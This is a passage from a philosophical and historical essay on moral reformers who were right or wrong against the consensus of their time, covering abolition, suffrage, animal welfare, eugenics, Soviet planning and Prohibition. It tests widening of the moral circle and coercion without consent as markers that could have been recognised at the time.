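# Moral Reformers Who Were Right and Wrong Against the Consensus of Their Time

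## Corrections, errors and the cases compared

Moral reformers try to change what their society permits, requires or condemns, and most of them start out in a minority. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) recall in their survey *Moral progress* that two hundred years ago the American economy thrived on slavery, women could not vote, and the idea of treating animals humanely was ridiculed. The people who challenged those arrangements now look right, but other reformers who were just as sure of themselves now look badly wrong. They include the Western admirers of Soviet planning and the supporters of eugenics, the programme of improving a population's heredity by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others.

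Telling the reformers who were right from those who were wrong is easy today, but it is much less clear whether anyone could have done so at the time. The question also matters for language models, which developers train partly on people's ratings of their answers. Raters who share the mistakes of their time may teach a model to dismiss a reformer who is right.

A *consensus* is the view that most people hold (majority consensus) or that most recognised authorities hold (expert consensus) in a given place and time. The two can differ. In 1881 an international congress of physicians in London voted to support experiments on living animals, while the British public was more divided. A *correction* is a reform position that opposed a consensus and that most people now judge right. An *error* is a reform position that its supporters held with confidence and that most people now judge wrong, whether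 or not it won for a time. Both words describe positions, since one person can hold both a correction and an error. A *marker* is a feature of a reform position, observable at the time, that someone proposes as a sign of correction or error.

### Six cases

British opponents of the slave trade formed their London committee in 1787, when Parliament, merchants and the established church mostly took the trade for granted. John Newton, a slave-ship captain who later became a clergyman, was devout and had no scruples about slavery. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to regard his part in the trade with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. In the United States, Pennsylvania began gradual emancipation in 1780, but federal law protected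 slavery in the South until the Civil War, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it in 1865. Many white Americans who disliked slavery preferred colonization, which aimed to end or ease it by moving Black Americans to Africa or elsewhere. The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, finds no enduring or successful moral campaign against slavery anywhere before the British one. Enslaved people had rebelled in many societies, though, so the earlier consensus had existed only among free people.

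The organised demand for women's suffrage in the United States dates from a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848. In Britain, John Stuart Mill asked the House of Commons in 1867 to give women the vote on the same terms as men, and lost by 196 votes to 73. Legislators of all parties shared the consensus against him, as did most clergy. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and the United States did so nationally in 1920. Britain gave some women the vote in 1918 and the rest in 1928.

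Parliament passed Britain's first animal welfare statute in 1822, banning cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep. Two years later, campaigners founded what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Antivivisection, the movement to restrict or abolish experiments on living animals, took shape in the 1870s around the writer Frances Power Cobbe, against the consensus of physiologists and physicians. An 1876 act required licences for experiments but did not ban them. The general demand for humane treatment counts as a correction. The demand to abolish all animal experiments counts as neither a correction nor an error, because people still disagree about it.

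Eugenics is the clearest error of the six cases. Francis Galton, an English scientist, proposed the selective breeding of humans in 1865 and coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Support collapsed after the Second World War and the exposure of Nazi practice, although some American states kept sterilising people into the 1970s.

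Soviet social engineering began as government policy. Stalin's first Five-Year Plan started in 1928, the state soon forced most peasants onto collective farms, and the famine of 1932–33 killed millions. Most Western governments and voters were hostile to the Soviet Union, but a minority of intellectuals saw it as a model for the future. The British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb published their long and admiring *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?* in 1935, after the famine.

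American campaigners against alcohol opposed ordinary habits for most of a century before they won. The Anti-Saloon League dates from 1893, and by 1917 even the American Medical Association opposed using alcohol as a medicine. Forty-six of the forty-eight states eventually ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which took effect in January 1920. The country repealed it in December 1933. Most people now think national Prohibition was a mistake, but they judge it less harshly than eugenics because drinking did fall and the harms that worried the campaigners were real.

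### A moving consensus

In these histories, who counts as being "against the consensus" depends on the date. Galton's ideas about eugenics were unusual in 1870. By the 1910s and 1920s eugenics had international congresses, university courses and the support of many leading biologists and physicians, and the dissenters were those who opposed it. An observer who trusted lone voices over authorities would therefore have been wrong to side with Galton in 1870 and right to side with his critics in 1925. Always trusting authorities would have worked no better, since it meant rightly doubting eugenics in 1870, when it had little influence, but wrongly supporting it in 1925, when its supporters had the power to sterilise people.

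Whether belief in Soviet planning went against the consensus depended more on place than on date. It was official doctrine in Moscow, where people could be killed for denying it, and a minority enthusiasm in London or New York. For opposition to slavery, both place and date mattered. A British abolitionist in 1860 agreed with the law, while a South Carolinian with the same opinions was in danger. Anderson (2013) observes in *The Social Epistemology of Morality* that the belief that people have a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus during the nineteenth century, so hardly anyone eventually needed to argue for a position that had begun as a correction.

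Standing alone against one's time, then, is not a marker of whether a reformer was right. A useful marker has to be some other feature of the position, and a contemporary must have been able to apply it without knowing the outcome. This rules out "the reform turned out to cause great suffering" but allows "the reform gives officials power to operate on people against their will", which anyone could have read in the Indiana bill of 1907. Some candidates break the rule less obviously. Describing a reform as "overcoming prejudice", for example, assumes that the old view was prejudice, which is exactly what the two sides disputed.

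### Kinds of moral progress

The fullest catalogue of corrections comes from two philosophers, Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. They work upward from cases that look like progress, among them the decline of slavery, wider political rights, the equal rights of women and better treatment of some animals, and they sort these into ten types:

1. better compliance with valid moral norms;
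2. better moral concepts, such as the concept of sexual harassment;
3. better understandings of the virtues, as when honour stops requiring violence;
4. better moral motivation, as when sympathy reaches beyond one's own group;
5. better moral reasoning, including the removal of arbitrary limits on who has basic rights;
6. proper demoralization, in which people stop condemning what was never wrong, such as interracial marriage or lending at interest;
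7. proper moralization, in which they start condemning what was wrong all along, such as duelling or foot-binding;
8. better understandings of moral standing, as when abolitionists pressed the equal status of Africans;
9. better understandings of what morality is, for instance that it is more than a bargain among those able to help or harm one another;
10. better understandings of justice, such as the idea that the living owe something to later generations.

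Buchanan and Powell also hold that a change is moral progress in the full sense only if people's moral capacities played a part in it. The Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to free men across the empire in 212. If he did so only to raise taxes or find soldiers, they regard the change as moral progress in a weaker sense at most. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, thinks this distinction is artificial and would count any morally welcome change as progress. The disagreement matters little for the six cases, because people campaigned with moral arguments in all of them.

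The catalogue has a more serious limit for anyone looking for markers, because the words "valid", "better" and "proper" presuppose the verdict. A Prohibitionist in 1915 would have classed the campaign against the saloon as proper moralization, and a eugenicist could have claimed the tenth type, since eugenicists talked constantly about duties to the unborn. The ten types therefore describe corrections that have already been identified, but do not help contemporaries identify them.

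### The hindsight problem

The people who now identify which reformers were right grew up in societies shaped by the winning reforms, and they learned their standards from the winners. This is the *hindsight problem*. *Trust the Process* (Sauer 2025) describes the worry that, had we been born in Imperial China, we would have seen the point of foot-binding and felt as sure of it as we now feel of the opposite. Sauer and colleagues also mention a companion argument from moral progress, which is that if earlier generations were deeply wrong about morality, we may be deeply wrong now.

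Moral realists answer that there are moral facts, which hold whatever anyone believes, and that a correction brings moral beliefs closer to them. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) gives the most ambitious recent version of this argument. By "liberal" Huemer means recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. He argues that values have moved in that direction for centuries and across many countries. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3, judicial torture disappeared from most of the world, and slavery is now illegal everywhere. Huemer sees no good reason why moral beliefs should have drifted so consistently one way if they came only from emotion, culture or genes, but the truth of liberalism would explain it.

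Critics have offered other explanations. Sauer and colleagues report the proposal that liberal norms spread because they offer people safety and because liberal societies cooperate better, which would produce the same trend without moral facts. Even if Huemer is right, a trend over seven centuries does little to help someone judge one reform in one decade. In 1925, for example, educated opinion had been moving toward eugenics for thirty years. Huemer's realism allows for this, since he accepts that perhaps only a small minority of moral beliefs amount to knowledge and that moral wisdom may take centuries to accumulate. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, say that the debate over realism concerns how to explain progress and provides no usable tool for detecting it.

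Pragmatists leave moral facts aside and ask whether a change solved a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, Philip Kitcher holds that people developed moral rules to deal with "altruism failures", situations in which members of a group act without regard for one another's interests. For Kitcher, progress means refining those rules so that they deal with such failures better. Elizabeth Anderson looks at how a change came about. She argues in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023) that if a society changed its norms through learning, that is a reason to think the new norms are better, and one that doesn't assume they are. She describes two kinds of learning, the reduction of bias and "experiments in living", in which people try out a norm and see how it goes.

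Emancipation provided such experiments in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all had to work out what free labour would mean after slavery. The freed people fought over the terms. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that in every case their participation brought more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments from first principles would have.

Sauer objects to the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's definition of progress as a learning process that enriches itself through experience, because bad people solve problems too. The officials at the Wannsee Conference, where the Nazi state coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, also used experience to address what they regarded as a problem. Sauer's point seems to be that no definition of progress should include what they did. Anderson's version seems better protected from this objection, because Anderson considers an experiment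 more trustworthy when all the affected parties help to design and interpret it, and the victims of Wannsee had no such part. The protection comes almost entirely from that condition rather than from the idea of problem-solving.

A less ambitious answer starts from cases on which nearly all present observers agree and works outward. Sauer and colleagues describe this as a common strategy, and they report the complaint that it takes the status quo for granted and may reinforce Eurocentric ideas. Musschenga and Meynen are less worried, and hold that a judgment of progress needs a basis its audience can share. A national moral tradition is enough for one's compatriots, and an overlap between several traditions is enough for a wider public. This makes the judgment usable, but a different audience might judge differently.

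Sauer thinks present agreement is more than one era's taste, because the later standards grew out of the earlier ones. He compares the change to a society of chess players who gradually adopt the rules of poker because some of them protest and the new rules suit more people, rather than waking up one morning with a new game. This reply has some force against the charge that present standards are purely arbitrary, but it is less useful for separating corrections from errors, since eugenics also grew out of respectable earlier values, by argument and by what looked to its supporters like learning.

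Buchanan and Powell treat all present moral verdicts as provisional, whatever theory of moral truth one accepts, but they hold that some conditions make a verdict more reliable: good factual information, knowledge of how norms have changed before, and discussion that does not shut out other points of view. Great inequality undermines these conditions. Where law or custom keeps women or Black people out of schools and skilled work, daily experience seems to confirm that they lack ability, and this false belief helps keep the exclusion in place. By these standards, an observer today is better placed to judge slavery or suffrage than an observer in 1850 was, for reasons that do not depend on already having the right opinions. Realists and pragmatists can both accept that. Today's observer has less of an advantage in judging the treatment of animals, because animals cannot join the discussion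 under any conditions and the verdict still rests entirely on what humans say on their behalf.

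## Widening the circle of beings who count

Abolition, women's suffrage and the first animal welfare laws each asked people to give weight to interests that law or custom had ignored or discounted. This widens the *moral circle*, the set of beings whose interests people hold to count morally. If reforms that were right usually widen the circle and mistaken ones usually do not, then widening is a sign that a reform is right, and people at the time could recognize it from the proposal itself.

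### Lecky and Singer

The image of a widening circle comes from the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky, in *History of European Morals* (1869). He described benevolent feeling as reaching only the family at first, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity, and finally the animal world. He used the image to defend the view that people grasp basic moral truths by intuition, not to forecast reforms. Critics of that view pointed out that infanticide, gladiatorial shows and slavery had all seemed innocent to some people. Lecky answered that moral standards differ from age to age but show "a unity of tendency", because people in every age rank kindness above cruelty, however few beings they are kind to.

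In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer turned this description into an argument. He reasons that someone defending an action to a group has to offer more than "it benefits me", because everyone else could say the same. "It benefits my family", "it benefits my village" and even "it benefits my society" fail for the same reason, so a consistent person ends up giving equal weight to the interests of all human beings. Singer thinks species is as arbitrary a boundary as race, so the "only justifiable stopping place" is when the circle includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain. This does not mean treating them all alike, because although a mouse's interest in avoiding pain counts as much as a similar human interest, a mouse has no education or plans to protect.

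Some people would go further. Singer quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold, who wrote that we still treat land as property, just as Odysseus treated the slave girls he hanged on his return from Troy. Singer replies that trying to imagine being a tree or a mountain yields "a perfect blank", so there is nothing to weigh. He concedes that this may only show the limits of his own time, much as the French revolutionaries' talk of "brotherhood" shows a male bias they did not notice.

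### Admission, standing and power

People use "widening the circle" for three different changes. A reform can admit beings who previously did not count at all, which is roughly what the 1822 cattle act did. It can also raise the standing of beings who already counted for something. Southern law in the 1850s treated the murder of an enslaved person as a crime, at least on paper, so abolition was more an enormous rise in standing than a first admission. Finally, a reform can give power to people whose interests already count. Hardly anyone in the Parliament of 1867 thought women's interests counted for nothing, and John Stuart Mill's father had argued in 1820 that women needed no vote because their fathers' and husbands' interests already included theirs.

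Being inside the circle therefore guarantees little. Lecky himself ranked the people in it, and wrote that civilised men belonged to a higher order of being than "semi-barbarians", even if the latter were happier. Beings who enter the circle without power, such as animals and people not yet born, also depend on others to say what they want, which gives anyone who claims to speak for them a good deal of freedom over what to say.

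### The argument, premise by premise

As a guide to new proposals, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Past corrections widened the moral circle.
2. The exclusions they ended rested on traits, such as skin colour or sex, that people later saw to be irrelevant.
3. So a new proposal that widens the circle is probably a correction.

Many past moral corrections widened the circle, if we count all three kinds of widening, but not all of them did. Buchanan and Powell's list of likely progress includes the spread of the rule of law, the fall in homicide and the end of the cruellest punishments. These changes mostly protected people whom everyone already counted.

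The larger gap is that this premise concerns only corrections. A marker has to be commoner among corrections than among errors, and the size of the difference decides how much it is worth. The odds that a proposal is a correction, once we learn that it widens the circle, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

*(share of corrections that widen the circle) ÷ (share of errors that widen the circle)*.

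Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of moral corrections widen the circle of beings who count. If only 20 percent of moral errors do, then learning that a proposal widens the circle multiplies the odds that it is a correction by four. If 60 percent of errors do, the odds increase by a factor of only one and a third, which is hardly worth knowing. A list of famous corrections can help show how often corrections widen the circle, but not how often errors do.

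Supporters of eugenics spoke of duties to the unborn. Future people will be able to suffer, and present choices affect them, so they fall within Singer's circle, which includes every being that can suffer. A eugenicist could therefore honestly have claimed to bring neglected beings into consideration. Singer's full principle counts against eugenics because it also requires equal weight for similar interests, and eugenicists gave an asylum inmate's interests less weight than their own. This objection depends on equal weighting, so widening the circle would not by itself have ruled out eugenics.

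Mistaken reformers are also likely to use universal language. Singer quotes Marx's remark that every rising class has to present its own interest as the common interest of society. He reads this as evidence that reasoning leads people to wider principles, and he may be right. But Marx's remark also implies that a movement seeking allies will talk about humanity whatever it intends to do.

The premise about irrelevant traits has a different weakness. It depends on how opinion later moves, which a contemporary cannot wait to see. Singer's consistency test helps when the defenders of an exclusion say only that the excluded are not "ours", but defenders of slavery usually also claimed that Africans lacked the capacity for freedom. An opponent had to show that this claim was false or irrelevant, and could have done either at the time. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters about animals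 is whether they can suffer, and that their inability to reason or talk is no excuse for tormenting them. Still, he needed an argument about those particular traits. Some exclusions survive such arguments, including the exclusion of small children from voting.

The abortion debate shows how much people can still disagree about which trait makes a being count. Opponents of abortion say that they widen the circle to include the fetus, and they often compare themselves to abolitionists. Lecky noted that most ancient opinion had regarded the fetus as part of the mother, that the Stoics thought the soul arrived with the first breath, that Justinian's code put its arrival at forty days after conception, and that modern laws protected the fetus as a distinct being from conception onward. He concluded that the question was one of physiology and lay entirely outside moral feeling. That seems at best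 half right, because two people can agree on every fact of embryology and still disagree about whether being human or being able to feel is what counts, and about what the law may demand of a pregnant woman. Calling the position a widening of the circle assumes one side's answer to these questions.

### Gods, ancestors and prisoners

Others doubt that the circle has widened overall. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that the history looks like steady expansion because people leave out whatever dropped out of the circle. Greek and Roman cities treated gods as parties to public business, with property, wishes and grievances. Families made offerings to their dead and held land partly on their behalf. Some animals were sacred. Modern Western societies have given up nearly all of this, and Europeans even ground Egyptian mummies into paint.

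Gwern anticipates the natural objection that nobody wronged the gods because gods do not exist, and cites an example from C. S. Lewis. People stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, and Lewis thought this was no more a moral advance than a man no longer setting mousetraps because he thinks he has no mice. But if we excuse the narrowings of the circle as changes in factual belief, we should treat the widenings the same way. Gwern suggests, for instance, that the United States no longer executes traitors because no traitor could seriously endanger it, and that it might start again if the danger returned.

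The strength of this objection depends on the example. Singer's criterion easily excludes gods and sacred stones, which on his view have no interests. The dead are harder to exclude because they once had wishes about their graves and estates. Prisoners are harder still, because nobody doubts that they exist and can suffer. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008, and asks whether prison is kinder than the measured floggings it replaced. But people in earlier centuries did not obviously care more about prisoners, so this looks to me less like a narrowing than a failure to widen the circle in the first place. Judicial torture is a better case of reversal. In parts of northern Europe it spread under Roman rule, receded, returned with the revival of Roman law, and disappeared again when modern states liberalised.

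Gwern's examples especially weaken the case for using the circle to see where history is heading and get there early. He compares this to claiming to know tomorrow's share prices, and asks why people who could foresee their own moral progress would not have made it already. He tentatively answers that moral opinion may be less efficient than a stock market, so an attentive or uncommitted person could sometimes be ahead of it. Any search for markers depends on this being true.

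### What fifteen million books can show

The economist Michael Jetter has tried to measure the trend directly. In the Economic Journal, Jetter (2026), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, tracks moral vocabulary in 15 million books from 1800 to 2000, in American and British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. He uses a standard psychological dictionary. Words about care, harm and fairness count as universal, because such values can apply to anyone, and words about loyalty and authority count as communal, because they tie people to a group. His measure for each year is simple:

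*universalism = share of universal words − share of communal words*.

The figure fell in all six languages, whereas it should have risen if the circle had expanded and books reflected it. Jetter finds the same pattern in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. In American English, according to his 2024 working paper, universal words fell from 0.39 percent of all words in the first decade of the nineteenth century to 0.33 percent in the last decade of the twentieth, while communal words rose from 0.65 to 0.72 percent. The decline remained when he dropped the three most common dictionary entries, when he took a random sample of at most 6,000 books a year, and when he looked only at fiction. In four of the six languages, the measure rose again in the later twentieth century, which Jetter suggests may be why recent commentators feel so sure that the circle is growing.

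Jetter also tested whether reasoning drives the expansion, using words such as "because" and "effect" as a rough proxy for reasoning. In years when those words became more frequent, both universal and communal language increased, and the net measure fell. Jetter notes that these are correlations, but they fit the history of eugenics and nationalism, whose supporters also gave reasons for their views.

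The finding is solid as a fact about vocabulary, but I doubt it tells us much about who counted. Between 1800 and 2000 slavery became illegal everywhere and women gained the vote in most countries, whatever happened to the word counts. The dictionary records that an author wrote "justice" but not for whom, so an author who demanded justice for white men alone scores as universal. It was designed to measure concern for all humans, so it misses animals. Successful reform may even lower the count, since people stop writing about the cruelty of a practice once it has gone. The communal list also includes ordinary words like "group" and "member", which would appear more often as more was written about organisations, even if nobody's loyalties changed. The result for fiction partly answers that worry.

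The categories also follow different trends. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam's *Twentieth century morality* studied moral words in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. According to Cosmos' *'Moral polarisation' in Anglophone world*, words about harm declined gently for most of the century and then rose from the 1980s, in-group words rose steadily after an early dip, and fairness words showed no clear trend. A single net figure does not show these differences. Jetter's result is a good reason not to speak of an obvious, continuous expansion, but it has little bearing on whether a particular proposal to widen the circle is right.

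### Animal protection in Nazi Germany

On 24 November 1933 the Nazi government enacted Germany's first nationwide animal protection law. The law, which German History in Documents and Images' *Animal Protection Law (November 24, 1933)* reproduces in full, banned unnecessary torture of animals, the force-feeding of poultry and the tearing of legs from live frogs. Painful experiments required a permit. Researchers had to use anaesthesia where the experiment allowed it, use no more animals than they needed, and use horses, dogs, cats or monkeys only if no other species would do. Unnecessary torture carried up to two years in prison. Four months earlier the same government had passed a law for the compulsory sterilisation of people with supposedly hereditary diseases.

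Taken alone, the animal law resembles others that most people now approve of, and protecting frogs wasn't wrong just because Nazis did it. The text contains nothing antisemitic, although the historians' note beside it explains that the limits on experiments suited propaganda about "Jewish" science as an offence against nature. The law doesn't refute the claim that widening the circle is a sign of a good proposal, but it does show that we can't infer from one such proposal that the rest of a movement's programme is good.

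The regime's kindness to animals and its cruelty to people were part of the same way of thinking. Deutschlandmuseum's *The first German animal welfare law* describes a ranking in which dogs and horses were loyal and honourable while rats were parasites, a word the Nazis also used for Jews. Heinrich Himmler praised the Germans' decency to animals and called it a crime against "our own blood" to worry about Russian forced labourers collapsing from exhaustion. In a passage quoted in CounterPunch's *Feeling Their Pain* (2016), Arluke and Sax's *Understanding Nazi Animal Protection and the Holocaust* (1992) concludes that Nazi identity depended on blurring the boundary between humans and animals. Singer also wants to weaken that boundary, but he would replace it with equal consideration, whereas the Nazis replaced it with a hierarchy of blood that placed some animals above some people.

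### Admits some and expels none

These cases suggest a stricter marker, one that requires a proposal to admit some beings, or raise their standing, without expelling any. Whether a proposal meets that requirement depends on how "expel" is defined.

The first international eugenics congress met in London in 1912, when eight American states had sterilisation laws. Indiana's law applied to inmates of state institutions whom officials classed as confirmed criminals, rapists, "idiots" or "imbeciles". If expelling people from the circle means ceasing to count their interests at all, a eugenicist could have denied doing it, because the state would go on feeding and housing the inmates and supporters described the operation as humane. Under that definition, using expulsion as a test for moral error would fail to cover eugenics, the clearest error of the period.

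It works better if expelling includes taking from a class of people a basic protection that everyone else keeps. The Indiana law did this openly by allowing forced surgery only on certain people, because of what their children might inherit.

The broader reading also risks condemning corrections such as abolition, which took property from slaveholders, and women's suffrage, which diluted men's votes. One way to avoid this is to ask whether everyone could hold the lost protection at once. Everyone can be safe from sale or forced surgery, but being a master requires someone else to be a slave. An abolitionist could have drawn that distinction in 1850, though a slaveholder would have answered that property was as basic a right as any.

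Read this way, the marker catches compulsory sterilisation, the Soviet state's treatment of "class enemies", and colonization, which would have taken from Black Americans a home that white Americans kept. It catches much less of the milder eugenics that only encouraged gifted couples to have more children, even though it rested on the same ranking of people. It misses Prohibition entirely, since that law restricted drinkers and non-drinkers alike. The marker therefore gives fairly strong evidence against the proposals it catches and only weak evidence in favour of the rest.

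People also cannot apply the test without first deciding who is in the circle. A devout Roman would have said that closing the temples expelled the gods, and each side of the abortion dispute can accuse the other of lowering someone's standing. That difficulty did not arise for sterilisation in 1912, because nobody disputed that the inmates of Indiana's institutions were human beings who could suffer. An observer could see what the law took from them without a theory of heredity.

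## Coercion of people who have not consented

Indiana's surgeons could operate on inmates without their consent. This suggests that a reform is probably an error if it coerces people who have not consented to it. This marker is easier to apply than the moral circle.

Kiener's article *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Force works on the body directly, as when guards lock someone in a cell. Under a threat, the person still acts but faces harm for refusing, as with a robber's demand and most laws. Philosophers disagree about whether a threat has to be wrongful to count as coercion. On some views the robber coerces, but a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon does not. A marker has to count both cases as coercion, because otherwise an observer would need to know whether a reform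 was legitimate before judging whether it was coercive.

Reforms also differ in whom they coerce. Some coerce people who wrong others, such as a slaveholder or a man who beats his horse. Many coerce bystanders, who have wronged nobody in particular but must pay a tax, obey a rule or serve in an army. And some coerce the people whose lives they promise to improve. One person can fit more than one of these descriptions, and reformers and their opponents often disagree about which one applies.

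### Mill's harm principle

The classical source for the marker is the harm principle in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Under this principle, society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Others may argue with him, plead with him or avoid him, but they may not force him. Mill adds that harm to others can justify interference but does not always do so, since anyone who wins a job or an examination harms the losers.

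The principle therefore permits force against people who wrong others but forbids forcing competent adults for their own benefit. Mill also allows the state to compel bystanders to give evidence in court, share in the common defence or save a life.

Mill's principle does not protect children or people in what he called "backward states of society". He thought despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Anyone who wanted to coerce a group for its own good could therefore stay within the letter of *On Liberty* by arguing that its members were like children. Eugenicists could make this argument because psychologists in the 1910s graded "feeble-minded" adults by mental age.

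"Harm to others" can also be interpreted too broadly. Mill quotes the secretary of a British temperance alliance, who said that the liquor trade violated his "social rights" by creating disorder and surrounding his path with dangers. Mill called this principle monstrous because it gave everyone a right to everyone else's perfect conduct. Yet he also held that having a child without a fair prospect of feeding and educating it was a crime against the child, and that the state could legitimately forbid couples without means to marry. Mill was concerned with poverty and low wages, and he was defending restrictions on marriage, not surgery. Still, a eugenicist who described sterilisation as protecting children from a wretched existence could have quoted him in support.

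### Indiana and Virginia

Sterilisations in Indiana began before the state passed its eugenics law in 1907. According to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *1907 Indiana Eugenics Law* (2007), Harry Sharp, a doctor at the state reformatory, claimed to have sterilised about 500 inmates between 1899 and 1909. A governor halted the programme in 1909 and the state's supreme court struck the law down in 1921, but legislators passed a new one in 1927 that allowed appeals to the courts. A state psychiatrist counted 141 people sterilised between a 1931 revision of the law and May 1934, including 88 who were between six and fifteen years old.

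Indiana sterilised roughly 2,500 people in all. The figure is approximate because institutions kept different records, and it includes Sharp's own claim. One scholar counted 2,424 operations up to 1963, including 1,193 after 1943, so almost half took place when the Nazi programme was already notorious or soon would be. Indiana repealed its sterilisation laws in 1974.

Virginia's 1924 sterilisation law reached the US Supreme Court through the case of Carrie Buck, who was eighteen at the time of her trial. She and her mother both lived in the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded, and officials classed her baby as feeble-minded too. The law let the colony's superintendent ask a board to approve a patient's sterilisation if he thought it best for the patient and for society. The patient received notice, a guardian and a hearing, and could appeal through the state's courts.

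In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes found nothing wrong with this procedure and accepted the state's reasons with almost no scrutiny. The Virginia court had found that Buck would probably have "socially inadequate offspring" and that the operation would promote both her welfare and society's. Holmes replied that the justices could not rule out such grounds as a matter of law. He reasoned that if the public could ask its best citizens for their lives, it could ask people who "sap the strength of the State" for a smaller sacrifice. He wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes".

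### The vaccination precedent

The vaccination case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). In 1902, as smallpox spread in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the board of health ordered every inhabitant without a recent successful vaccination to get one, free of charge. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him five dollars. He wanted to show that an earlier vaccination had made him seriously ill. The justices upheld the fine, reasoning that a community may protect itself against an epidemic in self-defence. They compared the duty to be vaccinated to conscription, and Holmes's remark about the best citizens echoes this.

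Jacobson v. Massachusetts was a much narrower precedent than Holmes made it in Buck v. Bell. Jacobson could pay a five-dollar fine and stay unvaccinated, while Carrie Buck had no option to pay and avoid surgery. Jacobson's lawyers told the court that no American state vaccinated people by force, and that Utah and West Virginia expressly prohibited it. The justices also allowed courts to intervene when a health board acted arbitrarily, and they did not rule that an adult must accept a vaccination that would seriously injure him.

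The harms also differed, since an unvaccinated man could infect his neighbours that month, while the harm attributed to Buck depended on future children she might never have and who might turn out well. Cambridge's order covered nearly every adult in the city, including the people who made it and could repeal it, whereas Virginia's law covered only inmates of certain institutions. Buck's lawyer objected to that restriction, and Holmes dismissed the objection as the "usual last resort of constitutional arguments". A reader in 1927 could have drawn these distinctions from the two opinions without taking a view on how heredity works.

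Teaching American History's introduction to *Buck v. Bell* puts the national total at almost 70,000 people sterilised, about 20,000 of them in California.

### Consent in Alberta and Sweden

Alberta's 1928 sterilization law at first required consent from the patient or a guardian. Dack, in *The Alberta Eugenics Movement and the 1937 Amendment*, describes how officials came to see this as a defect. The province's director of mental health complained that doctors strongly advised the operation for some patients but could not obtain consent. The health minister said only 400 people had been sterilized in nine years, when he thought 2,000 qualified. In 1937 the legislature let the province's eugenics board proceed without consent if the board saw a risk of mental injury to the patient or the patient's children.

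The board averaged thirteen cases in each hour-long session, less than five minutes a case. By the time Alberta repealed the law in 1972, the board had reviewed 4,785 cases and doctors had sterilised 2,835 people. Dack compares this with Germany, where nearly 375,000 people were sterilised between 1933 and 1945.

Sweden shows how hard it can be to tell who has consented. Doctors there sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, 93 per cent of them women. A 1941 law was based in principle on consent, but a government inquiry concluded in *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935–1975* (2000) that many people who had formally applied or agreed had done so under compulsion. *Regering och riksdag var anmärkningsvärt passiva* (2000), an article in the Swedish medical journal Läkartidningen, reports the inquiry's estimates that almost half of the operations were voluntary, about 6,000 took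 place without consent, and in another 15,000 cases the authorities made sterilisation a condition of leaving an institution or having an abortion. The inquiry found signs of persuasion or pressure in a further 6,000 cases and could not classify 4,000.

The number of coerced Swedes is 6,000, 21,000 or 27,000, depending on what counts as coercion. The middle figure seems the most defensible. Kiener reports an argument by the philosopher David Zimmerman that an offer coerces if the person making it is also keeping the other from something better. An institution that holds a woman and sets a condition for her release fits that description, even though the offer of discharge looks like a benefit and she can refuse it. The objection did not require hindsight, since Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman strongly criticised these conditions in 1947. The government and parliament took no visible notice.

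### Prohibition and its enforcement

Mill had already considered prohibition, because Maine banned the sale of liquor in 1851. He argued that such laws really restrict the buyer, since a state that makes wine impossible to obtain might as well forbid drinking it. He preferred to target people who had shown themselves dangerous, so that someone convicted of drunken violence could face a penalty for getting drunk again.

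The American campaigners had a better case than the one Mill mocked. Drunken husbands did beat their wives and spend the rent, and married women had little legal protection. But national Prohibition banned making, selling and transporting alcohol for everybody, not just for such men. People could still drink at home what they had bought before 1920, so the rich filled their cellars in advance.

Prohibition enforcement fell mostly on poorer people. In Williamson County, Illinois, members of the Ku Klux Klan acting as Prohibition agents raided the homes of Italian immigrants in 1923 and 1924. In Michigan, a court sentenced Etta Mae Miller, a mother of ten, to life in prison in 1928 because selling a small amount of liquor was her fourth felony. Public outcry over her sentence helped discredit the law.

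The federal government also required manufacturers to poison industrial alcohol so that nobody would drink it. Bootleggers stole it, tried to purify it and sold it anyway. Officials responded by ordering stronger poisons, and hundreds of people died. Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, a leader of the campaign that had promised to rescue drinkers from alcohol, defended the policy against critics. He said that anyone who drank the poisoned alcohol was committing suicide.

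### Corrections that used force

The simple marker of coercion without consent fits sterilisation and Prohibition, but it also fits abolition, since slaveholders had not agreed to give up what the law called their property. Parliament's act of 1833 gave them £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. Taxpayers paid for this, including many who had never owned anyone, while the roughly 800,000 people the act was supposed to free received nothing.

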